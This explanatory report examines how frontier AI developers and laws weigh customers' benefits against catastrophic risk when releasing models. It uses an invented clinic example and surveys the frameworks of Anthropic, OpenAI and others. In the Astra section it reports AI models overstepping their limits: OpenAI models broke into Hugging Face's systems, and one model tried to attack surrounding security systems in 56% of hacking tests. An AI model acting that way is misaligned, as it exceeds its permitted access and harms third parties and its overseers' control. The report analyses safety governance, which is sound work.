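# How much credit an AI developer should get for its customers' benefits when it justifies a risky release

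## What is weighed when a developer decides to release a model?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and sell access to them. Each time a developer finishes a model, it must decide whether to release it. The abilities that make a model useful to a programmer or a biologist can also help a criminal break into a hospital's computers or a terrorist acquire a biological weapon. Developers build in safeguards against such uses, but safeguards sometimes fail, so a developer that releases a model accepts some risk on other people's behalf. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the danger from AI could come from a small number of these decisions.

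One reason a developer can give for releasing a model is that it will do a lot of good for its users. A risk-benefit determination is a developer's stated judgment on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. Such judgments are hard to trust or do without, mostly because the people who benefit are often not the ones who bear the risk, and the developer making the judgment earns money only if it releases the model.

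### From the developer to the bystander

Suppose a developer finishes a model that reads medical records and writes software better than its earlier ones. One customer, a small company that makes software for clinics, adapts the model into an assistant that drafts doctors' notes and flags overlooked test results. The doctors are the end users. Another customer, a criminal group paying under a false name, uses the model's programming ability to attack the water supply of a large region. The people who live there are bystanders, who face the model's risks even though they don't use it and didn't agree to those risks.

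Researchers describe AI supply chains in much the same way as the invented example. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls the last link the "recipient", someone who experiences what the AI does but had no part in producing it. Real chains are more complicated than the invented one because end users can reach a model directly or through other firms, and one company can play several roles at once, as *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes.

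In this example, the clinics pay $5 million a year for the assistant, which saves them $9 million worth of doctors' time. The software company pays $2 million of that $5 million to the developer and spends another $1.5 million on its own engineers and support staff. The developer spends $1 million running the model for this customer. So each year the clinics are $4 million better off, the software company $1.5 million and the developer $1 million. The people in the region with the water supply gain nothing, and they bear most of the losses when the attack happens.

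Everyone in the chain bears some risk. The developer risks lawsuits and its reputation. The software company will lose the clinics' business if the assistant keeps missing tumours. Patients gain when the assistant catches a tumour and suffer most when it misses one, and probably nobody asked them whether they accept that risk. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes how an error introduced in a developer's model update can spread to every product that other firms have built on the model.

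Customers can push losses onto others too. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that deploy AI, puts the expected damage to society from a security breach at (1 + e) · p · L, where p is the chance of a breach, L is the firm's own loss, and e is the extra loss to outsiders as a multiple of L. If the software company would lose $10 million in a breach and the yearly chance is 1%, its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. If patients and others would lose a further $20 million, e is 2 and the total expected loss is $300,000 a year. A company that considers only its own expected loss may deploy more AI than is good for society as a whole.

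No one in the chain sees all of this. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations and typical failures but don't know how people will use them. The firms that adapt a model for the settings where harm occurs are often smaller and less technically capable. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about a flaw further up the chain. For the worst harms, though, the developer's position matters most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, concluded that action by customers or end users would come too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. The software company in the example can make its assistant safer for patients, but it can do nothing to protect the water supply.

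### Revenue and benefit

A downstream benefit is a gain that customers, their users or the wider public get from a released model. It does not include the developer's revenue. In the example, the developer receives $2 million from the software company, and the downstream benefit is $5.5 million, made up of $4 million for the clinics and $1.5 million for the software company. A developer that wanted a more impressive number could quote the $9 million of doctors' time. That is the gross benefit, which counts all the value that anyone obtained with the model, regardless of what would have happened without it. The incremental benefit is only the part that would not have existed without this release, net of the customer's own costs. It would be less than $5.5 million if the clinics could have bought a nearly equal assistant built on a rival's model.

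Some benefits don't appear in anyone's financial accounts. If the assistant detects a case of tuberculosis early, the people the patient would have infected are better off, but none of them pays the developer or the software company. Economists call this an external benefit.

Revenue is a poor measure of the public's gain. It can overstate the gain, because it includes what the criminal group pays for its subscription, and it can also understate it. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators decided how much social benefit should outweigh the risk of one death. The regulators took a ratio from aviation, whose benefits they had estimated from company revenues, and applied it to ships. Koessler and colleagues warn that this method would miss a lot for AI, since many benefits to society, such as fundamental scientific advances, may never show up in a company's sales.

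### What counts as the risk

Safety engineers define risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, separate inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains after them. Say the developer in the example estimates that, with no safeguards, there is a 1 in 50 chance each year that someone uses the model for an attack that costs bystanders $10 billion. It then filters dangerous requests, checks who its customers are and watches for suspicious accounts, and the estimate falls to 1 in 500. That is the residual risk, and it is what the developer has to justify. (Real estimates are much shakier. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are also the rarest.)

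Developers increasingly prefer to discuss marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what other available models already pose. If criminals could do nearly as well with a rival's model, the marginal risk is small, even though the residual risk is still 1 in 500. Considering marginal risk is reasonable, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. If each company measures itself against the last release, total risk can keep rising even though each increase looks small. Koessler and colleagues describe a worse case, in which each developer behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.

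A risk threshold is a level of risk or capability beyond which a developer may not release a model unless safeguards bring the risk down. In older industries, the level is usually a number. British nuclear regulators, for instance, treat a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. AI developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk, such as whether a model can give meaningful help to a novice who wants to build a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' safety frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues partly defend this approach on the grounds that evaluators can measure capabilities far more reliably than risks. For now, they would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

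To justify a release, a developer can write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method dates from the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts: the argument, the evidence, the objective (that the system is "safe enough") and the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds. A safety case for the clinic assistant would therefore provide little evidence about the safety of the same model when anonymous programmers use it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI researchers use the term without following much of the original practice. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout their development, whereas AI safety cases tend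 to start from a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong with it.

None of this settles how safe "safe enough" is, and that is where benefits can come in.

### A limit or a balance

A developer can decide whether to release a model in two basic ways. It can set a limit that the risk must stay below whatever the benefits, or it can balance the two, so that larger benefits permit larger risks.

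The classic comparison comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 document from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace-safety regulator. It derives the limit from the idea that every individual has an unconditional right to some level of protection. It then weighs the cost of each safety measure against the harm that measure would prevent. A developer that weighs a whole release against its residual risk is making a broader comparison of the same kind.

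The two approaches give different results for the invented release. A 1 in 500 annual chance of $10 billion in damage is an expected loss of $20 million a year. One clinic-software company, with $5.5 million in downstream benefits, can't outweigh that. Ten such companies can, with $55 million, although people in the region are still just as likely to lose their water. Under a risk limit of 1 in 1,000, the release fails no matter how many customers benefit. If better safeguards reduce the risk to 1 in 2,000, it passes, and it would pass even if the model were useful to no one.

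HSE found fault with both limits and cost-benefit balancing. Regulators who rely on limits tend to base decisions on unrealistic worst cases, so they overestimate risks and impose disproportionate costs. Balancing sets no upper bound on risk, and it leaves out the view that some hazards are morally unacceptable whatever their benefits. It has a further problem for AI, because someone has to estimate the harms and benefits. Ziosi and colleagues judge cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, particularly where the harms are hard to quantify.

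HSE combined the two. Above an upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. For members of the public who have a risk imposed on them in society's wider interest, HSE set that limit at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Below about 1 in a million per year, it usually requires no further action to reduce the risk. Between those levels, people may accept the risk for the sake of the benefits, provided that the operator keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable. Some AI companies have adopted a similar structure. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for a halt at a "critical" threshold and for weighing risks against benefits below it.

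Even a strict limit depends partly on benefits. Koessler and colleagues read the phrase "whatever the benefits" as an instruction to the person who applies the limit. Whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits, and can set it higher for an activity that society badly wants. So a supporter of limits can agree that customers' gains matter and still object to a developer citing them just before a release.

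### Why count the benefits, and why be wary

The argument for counting customers' benefits is that withholding a useful model also harms people. If the developer in the example waits a year, the clinics and the software company lose $5.5 million, and some patients' overlooked test results stay overlooked. HSE used the example of electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by lighting and heating homes and running life-support machines. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that regulation makes products less likely to cause harm but can also directly reduce their benefits and discourage innovation.

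The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies this weighing to an extreme case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He argues that there is no risk-free baseline, because 170,000 people die every day without superintelligent AI, and he compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live, or 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely and medicine stops aging. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching at once raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) · 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, and his analysis often favours some delay once he adds the option of waiting while safety improves. Still, the 97% figure shows that weighing benefits against risks, with no limit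 on the acceptable risk, can permit a very dangerous release if the assumed benefit is large enough.

The case for caution depends more on who weighs the benefits against the risks than on how large the benefits are. The developer profits from the release. If it holds a model back to make it safer, it alone loses ground to competitors, while the safety benefits go to society at large. The expert survey describes this as moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others will bear the harm. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that AI firms capture large private gains without bearing the full social costs. The developer also chooses much of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to decide in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, and that uncertain estimates leave them room to produce the result they want. Developers have similar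 room when estimating benefits, because they can choose which customers to ask.

Lawsuits could in principle make developers pay for the harm their models cause, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay. The main difficulty is proving causation, especially when the harm results from interactions among many AI agents. Courts have only begun to deal with such questions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats California's suit against OpenAI as a test of how far existing law can hold AI companies accountable.

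For these reasons, many people who think benefits should count would rather not let developers assess them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than airlines or manufacturers, set the limit on catastrophic failures at one per billion flight hours. AI developers set their own risk tolerance, mostly implicitly, through the safeguards they choose. Amodei, who runs one of these developers, proposes mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government with the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that could speed up the other three.

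## Which frontier safety frameworks and laws let benefits count?

The companies that train the most capable models use documents called frontier safety frameworks to set out how they decide on a release. In a framework, a company names the dangers it tests for, the safeguards it will apply and the people who make the decision.

Anthropic's policy most clearly lets benefits count, because it calls for an explicit judgment on whether a model's benefits justify its risks. OpenAI considers only whether its safeguards have made the risk small enough, although it may relax them if a competitor has been careless. Laws in California and New York require developers to publish a framework but don't specify whether to consider benefits.

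### How Anthropic moved from a limit to a balance

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The one exception, in a footnote, let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed the same threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own release would then add little risk.

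Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. The version it listed as current on December 2, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8. The company no longer promises to keep absolute risk below an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. Instead, it recommends safeguards for the whole industry but warns that it can't commit to following all of them alone. It also promises to explain in regular Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

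Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one stops to build better safeguards while the others carry on with weak ones, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to plan for.

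Anthropic (2026) also cited practical difficulties when it announced the rewrite. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. An extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Governments had also moved slowly. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report calls the highest standard of security for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

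These reasons explain why one company finds a fixed limit hard to keep, but they have little to do with customers, and most would apply equally to a model that nobody found useful. A company that gives up the limit needs another ground for calling a release acceptable, which is why it turns to benefits. The ambiguity of the tests doesn't support this change well, because if Anthropic can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons, it also can't tell how large the benefits must be to make up for the risk. With a fixed limit, a company that is unsure can at least assume the model has crossed it, as Anthropic did under its old policy by applying the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

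Part of the limit remains. If Anthropic has built, or will soon build, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors have such models and can all make that argument, Anthropic commits to matching or exceeding their efforts to reduce risk, with delays if necessary. Neither commitment has an exception for very useful models, so benefits matter most when Anthropic is competing with less careful companies.

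### One sentence on benefits

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it estimates the residual risk from each danger and then the overall risk. Next, it makes a risk-benefit determination, which it describes in one sentence: it will explain whether, and if so why, it believes "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits."

Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic refers to benefits "to the world". Under that wording, the doctors' time that the clinics save in the invented example would count, and the developer's own profit presumably would not. A developer with this policy could still cite either the gross benefit of $9 million or the much smaller incremental benefit. It wouldn't have to quantify anything or consider whether the people who gain are the people at risk.

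The rules on risk are much more detailed. Anthropic must document its threat models, evaluations and safeguards for each model that a report covers. For the danger that AI will automate AI research, it defines the threshold numerically. The threshold is reached if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation. According to a footnote, if AI systems normally improve each year by the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would mean improving by the equivalent of an 81-fold increase. There is no comparable definition of when a benefit is large enough to justify a release.

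The risk-benefit determination can also come months after the release it is supposed to justify, because Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every model. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but it doesn't have to give a new account of the benefits. Anthropic also expects to analyse similar models together, which avoids repetition but can hide the fact that one of them adds some risk and hardly any benefit.

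### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Anthropic must give a fuller explanation if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry and justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its own contribution to that risk is relatively small. It must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors and how the comparison affected its assessment. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, and analyse the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models available or advancing the frontier.

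This argument can reverse the result. Suppose a rival's model already exposes the region in the example to a 1 in 500 chance each year of the $10 billion attack on its water supply, and the developer's release would raise the chance to 1 in 450. The marginal risk is 1/450 − 1/500, or 1 in 4,500. The release therefore adds an expected loss of about $2.2 million a year, compared with the $20 million that the developer would have to outweigh if it took responsibility for a 1 in 500 risk. The $5.5 million in benefits from a single clinic-software company would outweigh the $2.2 million, as long as the clinics couldn't have got the same help from the rival's model. The release would still put people in the region in slightly more danger.

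In this context, Anthropic mainly cites its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy, rather than benefits to customers. These aren't downstream benefits in the usual sense, since they come from the company's position in the industry and not from anyone's use of the model. They are a better justification than the clinics' savings in one respect, because the people who depend on the water supply also gain if a careful company at the frontier really makes the whole industry safer. But it is hard to measure how much safer the industry becomes because one company stays at the frontier, and a company is a poor judge of how much good it does.

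Anthropic has built in some protection against abuse of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's Board of Directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and then share it with the Board and the Trust.

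A claim about customers' benefits therefore gets less scrutiny than a claim about competitors. If Anthropic argued that a model's risk was considerable but outweighed by the benefits to its users, and didn't mention other companies' models, the two executives could approve the report on their own.

### Outside reviewers and benefits

Anthropic must commission an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at other times. The reviewers see an almost complete version of the report. They say whether it contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with any key claims, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also judge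 whether the company had good reasons for what it removed from the public version.

Benefits aren't among these topics. A reviewer could still raise them, because the risk-benefit determination is arguably a key claim, and Anthropic restricts what reviewers publish only to protect confidential information. But the selection criteria make this less likely. Anthropic looks for people with experience testing models for dangerous capabilities, especially those who know how such tests can mislead. An expert in detecting when a model is only pretending to share its developer's goals may not know how to check whether a clinic saved $9 million.

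METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) illustrates what a good review can add. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the August 2026 report and much other unpublished data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and it thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. An equally good independent review of benefits would need data from customers, and people who know how to measure productivity.

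Such reviews may soon be required. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had written that it didn't think its newest released model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The duty to commission a review depends on whether a particular model crosses the threshold, so it's unclear whether the announcement triggers one.

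### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's written policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), bases release decisions on risk alone. It covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model has "High" capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI may release a model at either level only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

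An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are good enough. It considers four things:

- how capable the model is
- what severe harms could result
- what safeguards are in place and how well they work
- the baseline risk from other companies' models

OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the committee's recommendation, and a committee of the board provides oversight. Benefits aren't one of the four inputs.

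Benefits do have some influence on the choice of safeguards. The committee tries to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. If two filters would both stop the criminal group in the example, but one would also block half of the clinics' requests, OpenAI has a reason to choose the other, though no stated reason to release the model without either filter.

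The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The $10 billion attack in the example would qualify only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people. OpenAI has safeguards against lesser harms, but it wouldn't use this framework to decide whether they were sufficient.

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply the test to Astra, its first Critical model. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It announced that it would develop the Preparedness Framework further, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026)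 described as a rewrite. But on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still used the existing framework and concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release.

The case for release rested on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested whether the models, when given very hard hacking exercises, would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Benefits affected who would get access. OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to more people who defend computer systems. It also warned ordinary users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate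 work. OpenAI therefore accepted a loss of benefits to reduce the risk, and didn't use the benefits to excuse the risk that remained.

Leaving benefits out of the test doesn't guarantee safer releases. OpenAI hasn't put a number on "sufficiently", so a committee member who expects a model to do a lot of good can accept a slightly weaker safeguard, perhaps without noticing. Anthropic's approach at least requires the company to state the trade-off, so others can dispute it. But it also gives Anthropic a respectable argument for releasing a model that would fail a strict test of risk.

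### How far OpenAI can follow a careless competitor

OpenAI has its own clause on marginal risk, which applies when another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm the release, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area. To do so, it must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports this last claim.

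OpenAI's clause is more permissive than Anthropic's in that OpenAI doesn't have to show that anyone benefits from the change. Anthropic's clause requires an analysis of benefits and, when the argument plays a major role, the approval of the Board and the trust. But OpenAI's clause is stricter in another way, because if a rival releases a model with a poor filter against requests for help with cyberattacks, OpenAI still needs a better filter than the rival's. Anthropic's clause sets no such minimum, although Anthropic separately promises to maintain or improve its current protections against chemical and biological weapons.

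Both companies judge for themselves whether an increase in risk is meaningful. A company about to lose customers may consider an increase too small to matter when the people exposed to it might disagree. OpenAI's requirement of a public acknowledgement helps, because it lets outsiders at least ask how the company reached its conclusion.

### Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon

Under the second version of its framework, Meta records a model's anticipated benefits when it plans the model, but decides whether to release it according to the residual risk. In the 2025 version, Meta said it considered benefits so that it could find safeguards that would deal with serious risks without destroying what made the model worth building. That is a sensible reason to choose safeguards carefully, but it doesn't imply that a useful model should be allowed to be more dangerous than a useless one.

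Google DeepMind went further when it introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. It wanted to consider the overall balance of benefits and risks, and the setting in which people would use a model, when planning how to deal with the model's dangers. It didn't explain how to strike that balance. In its 2025 revision, it added that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This resembles OpenAI's and Anthropic's marginal-risk clauses, but has fewer conditions.

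Under its 2025 framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. It commits to pausing if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently mitigate. Amazon committed the same year not to deploy models that exceed its risk thresholds unless they have appropriate safeguards. Neither commitment depends on how much customers would gain.

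### What the laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, how it reduces the risk, and how it reviews both before deploying a model. The law doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and it neither requires nor forbids weighing benefits. But because a developer must follow its own framework, any rule it includes about benefits becomes binding.

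That may be one reason why companies keep their legal documents apart from their voluntary ones. Anthropic deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework, so its commitment to explain the benefits of its models is voluntary. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet the requirements of both California and the EU. Under this framework, OpenAI may deploy a model if the residual risk is within acceptable levels, allowing for a safety margin. Otherwise, it must add safeguards until the risk is low enough. The rule mentions neither benefits nor competitors. The framework also covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so the attack on the water supply would count.

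SB 53 doesn't count information against a model if people can easily find it from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exception by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same dangerous answer. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about how a developer manages it. An exaggerated claim about benefits doesn't obviously fall under that prohibition, though a prosecutor might argue that it does if the developer used the claim to justify a risk.

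New York came closer to a legal test that could let benefits count. Its RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. American courts often decide whether a risk is unreasonable by comparing it with the usefulness of the activity and the cost of making it safer, so developers would probably have cited their customers' benefits. The amended act drops the ban and, like California's law, requires developers to publish a framework.

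The EU is stricter about the decision itself. Developers can voluntarily sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define levels of risk, usually by what a model can do, and explain which levels they consider acceptable. They then add a safety margin and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable. The Act defines risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, which leaves no obvious place for benefits. A developer could still try to justify a higher level of acceptable risk by citing what its customers would gain, but it would have to defend that choice to the European AI Office, which receives its framework and its reports on individual models.

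| Framework or law | Where benefits count | Method | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: all Risk Reports | Final judgment on whether risks are justified | Written explanation in any form | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes outside reviewers |
| Anthropic: reports that rely on marginal risk | Additional analysis of benefits | Written explanation, including effects on safety research and policy | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |
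| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Only indirectly, in the choice of safeguards | Preference for less disruptive measures | Safety Advisory Group, leadership and a board committee |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Not in the rule for accepting risk | Residual risk, with a safety margin | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts where appropriate |
| Meta: second version | Planning | Record of anticipated benefits; release depends on residual risk | Meta |
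| EU Code of Practice | Not in the definition of risk | Levels of risk that the developer defines and justifies | European AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developer's choice | Developer's published framework | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Developer's choice | Developer's published framework | State authorities |

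## What benefits have developers cited for their own releases?

Anthropic has probably published the fullest account of the benefits that it thinks justify its risks. Most of these benefits come from the company's own work, such as safety research and advice to governments, and its customers' gains are a small part of the account. There is better evidence of downstream benefits from a release that Anthropic limited to people who defend computer systems, because they can count the security flaws they find, though nearly all the figures come from Anthropic.

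### The February 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under the policy that replaced a fixed limit with a risk-benefit determination. It has 74 pages on four kinds of catastrophic risk and about four on benefits. Anthropic rated the risks as low or very low and concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work keeps the company in a position to do various potentially beneficial things. This determination is two sentences long and contains no figures.

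Anthropic focuses on what it calls its "differential impacts", meaning its impacts beyond those of the AI industry as a whole. It puts extra effort into especially beneficial uses of its models, develops safety practices other companies could copy, and informs the public and governments about AI. Only three of its 13 examples concern what customers do with the models. The other ten include open-source tools for testing how models behave, methods for blocking misuse, advice to policymakers on export controls, and the Risk Reports themselves.

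Anthropic has a good reason to leave out most of its customers' gains, because if it closed tomorrow, the clinics in the invented example could probably buy a similar assistant built on a rival's model. But the benefits it does count come from its position at the frontier, not from any particular model. Its argument therefore applies equally to a model that hardly anyone wants and one that helps thousands of doctors, provided that releasing the model keeps Anthropic competitive. This makes it little help in deciding whether to release a particular model now or work on its safeguards for another month.

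Anthropic also says that building powerful models may help other developers, who may have weaker safeguards, to build them sooner, but it doesn't estimate this effect. Other developers can train on its models' outputs, learn from its methods and see that there is money to be made. Anthropic thinks faster progress could increase the danger, for instance by leaving less time for safety research, or reduce it, for instance by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It isn't sure which effect is larger. So Anthropic weighed benefits it hadn't measured against harms that included an effect of unknown size and direction. That may be acceptable when risks are low, but the term "cost-benefit test" suggests more calculation than Anthropic did.

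### Ten thousand scientists

The February report describes customers' gains in terms of discounts, partnerships and a count of users. Anthropic gives nonprofits 70–75% off two subscription plans. A dedicated team gives users with a social purpose the same kind of support that the company's biggest customers get, and the company has begun partnerships in the life sciences. It has also built connectors that give its model, Claude, access to scientific literature. More than 10,000 scientists had used them in the previous 28 days.

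That count shows that many scientists thought the connectors were worth trying, but not what they achieved with them. If 2,000 of the scientists each saved five hours that month and the other 8,000 each lost half an hour on fruitless searches, the net gain would be 10,000 − 4,000 = 6,000 hours. If all 10,000 lost half an hour, the number of users would be the same, but the net loss would be 5,000 hours. Saving time also isn't the same as making a discovery. Anthropic believes its genomics tools help Claude contribute significantly to research, but it gives no example of a finding.

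The discounts have a similar problem. If a charity would have paid full price anyway, the discount just moves money from Anthropic to the charity. If the charity could only afford Claude at the lower price, the discount makes new uses possible, but their value depends on what the charity does with the model.

Anthropic wrote that this brief section of its report "may become more load-bearing" if the risks from its models rose, in which case it might go into more detail. A small risk does need less justification than a large one, but good evidence of benefits takes time to collect. A company that starts measuring only once the risk has risen will probably have to decide on its next few releases before it has any results. Similarly, newer models came out before Anthropic's laboratory trial on biological risk was finished.

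Anthropic's separate *Public Benefit Report* (2026) provides some stronger evidence. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, describes how Claude is helping the World Health Organization's Africa office respond to an Ebola outbreak. The office's situation report used to take up to a full day to write and now takes under an hour. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases. The dashboards also showed that the clinics had seen over 6,000 women during pregnancy but health workers had attended only 1,762 births, a gap in maternity care that the team is now investigating.

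The table below grades the evidence for these and other benefits. "Weak" evidence shows only what Anthropic did or how many people used something. "Moderate" evidence shows a change that outsiders could check. Strong evidence would be an independent measurement of how much better off people are than they would have been without the model, but none of these claims has such a measurement.

| Claimed benefit | Evidence | Grade | What is missing |
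|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts for nonprofits | Price cut of 70–75% | Weak | What the nonprofits achieved |
| Connectors for scientists | Over 10,000 users in 28 days | Weak | Time saved or discoveries made |
| Safety tools and methods | Published work that Anthropic describes as widely used | Moderate | How much safer other companies' models became |
| Policy advice | Support for California's SB 53, which passed | Weak | Whether the law would have passed anyway |
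| Faster Ebola reports | Under an hour, down from up to a day | Moderate | The usual time before, and any effect on the outbreak |
| Clinic dashboards | Spike in pneumonia and gap in maternity care | Moderate | Any effect on patients |
| Finding security flaws | More than 33,000 serious flaws | Moderate | How many attacks this prevented |

### What changed by August

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than 60 pages on misalignment alone, the danger that a model acts in harmful ways its developer didn't intend. The company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but recent incidents in tests of models' hacking abilities had made it less certain.

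Anthropic also corrected one of its February risk ratings. For 11 months, about 50,000 contractors had been able to use its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. The company reviewed the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it now rates the biological risk in February as "low" instead of "very low". The February cost-benefit test therefore relied on a risk estimate that Anthropic now considers too optimistic.

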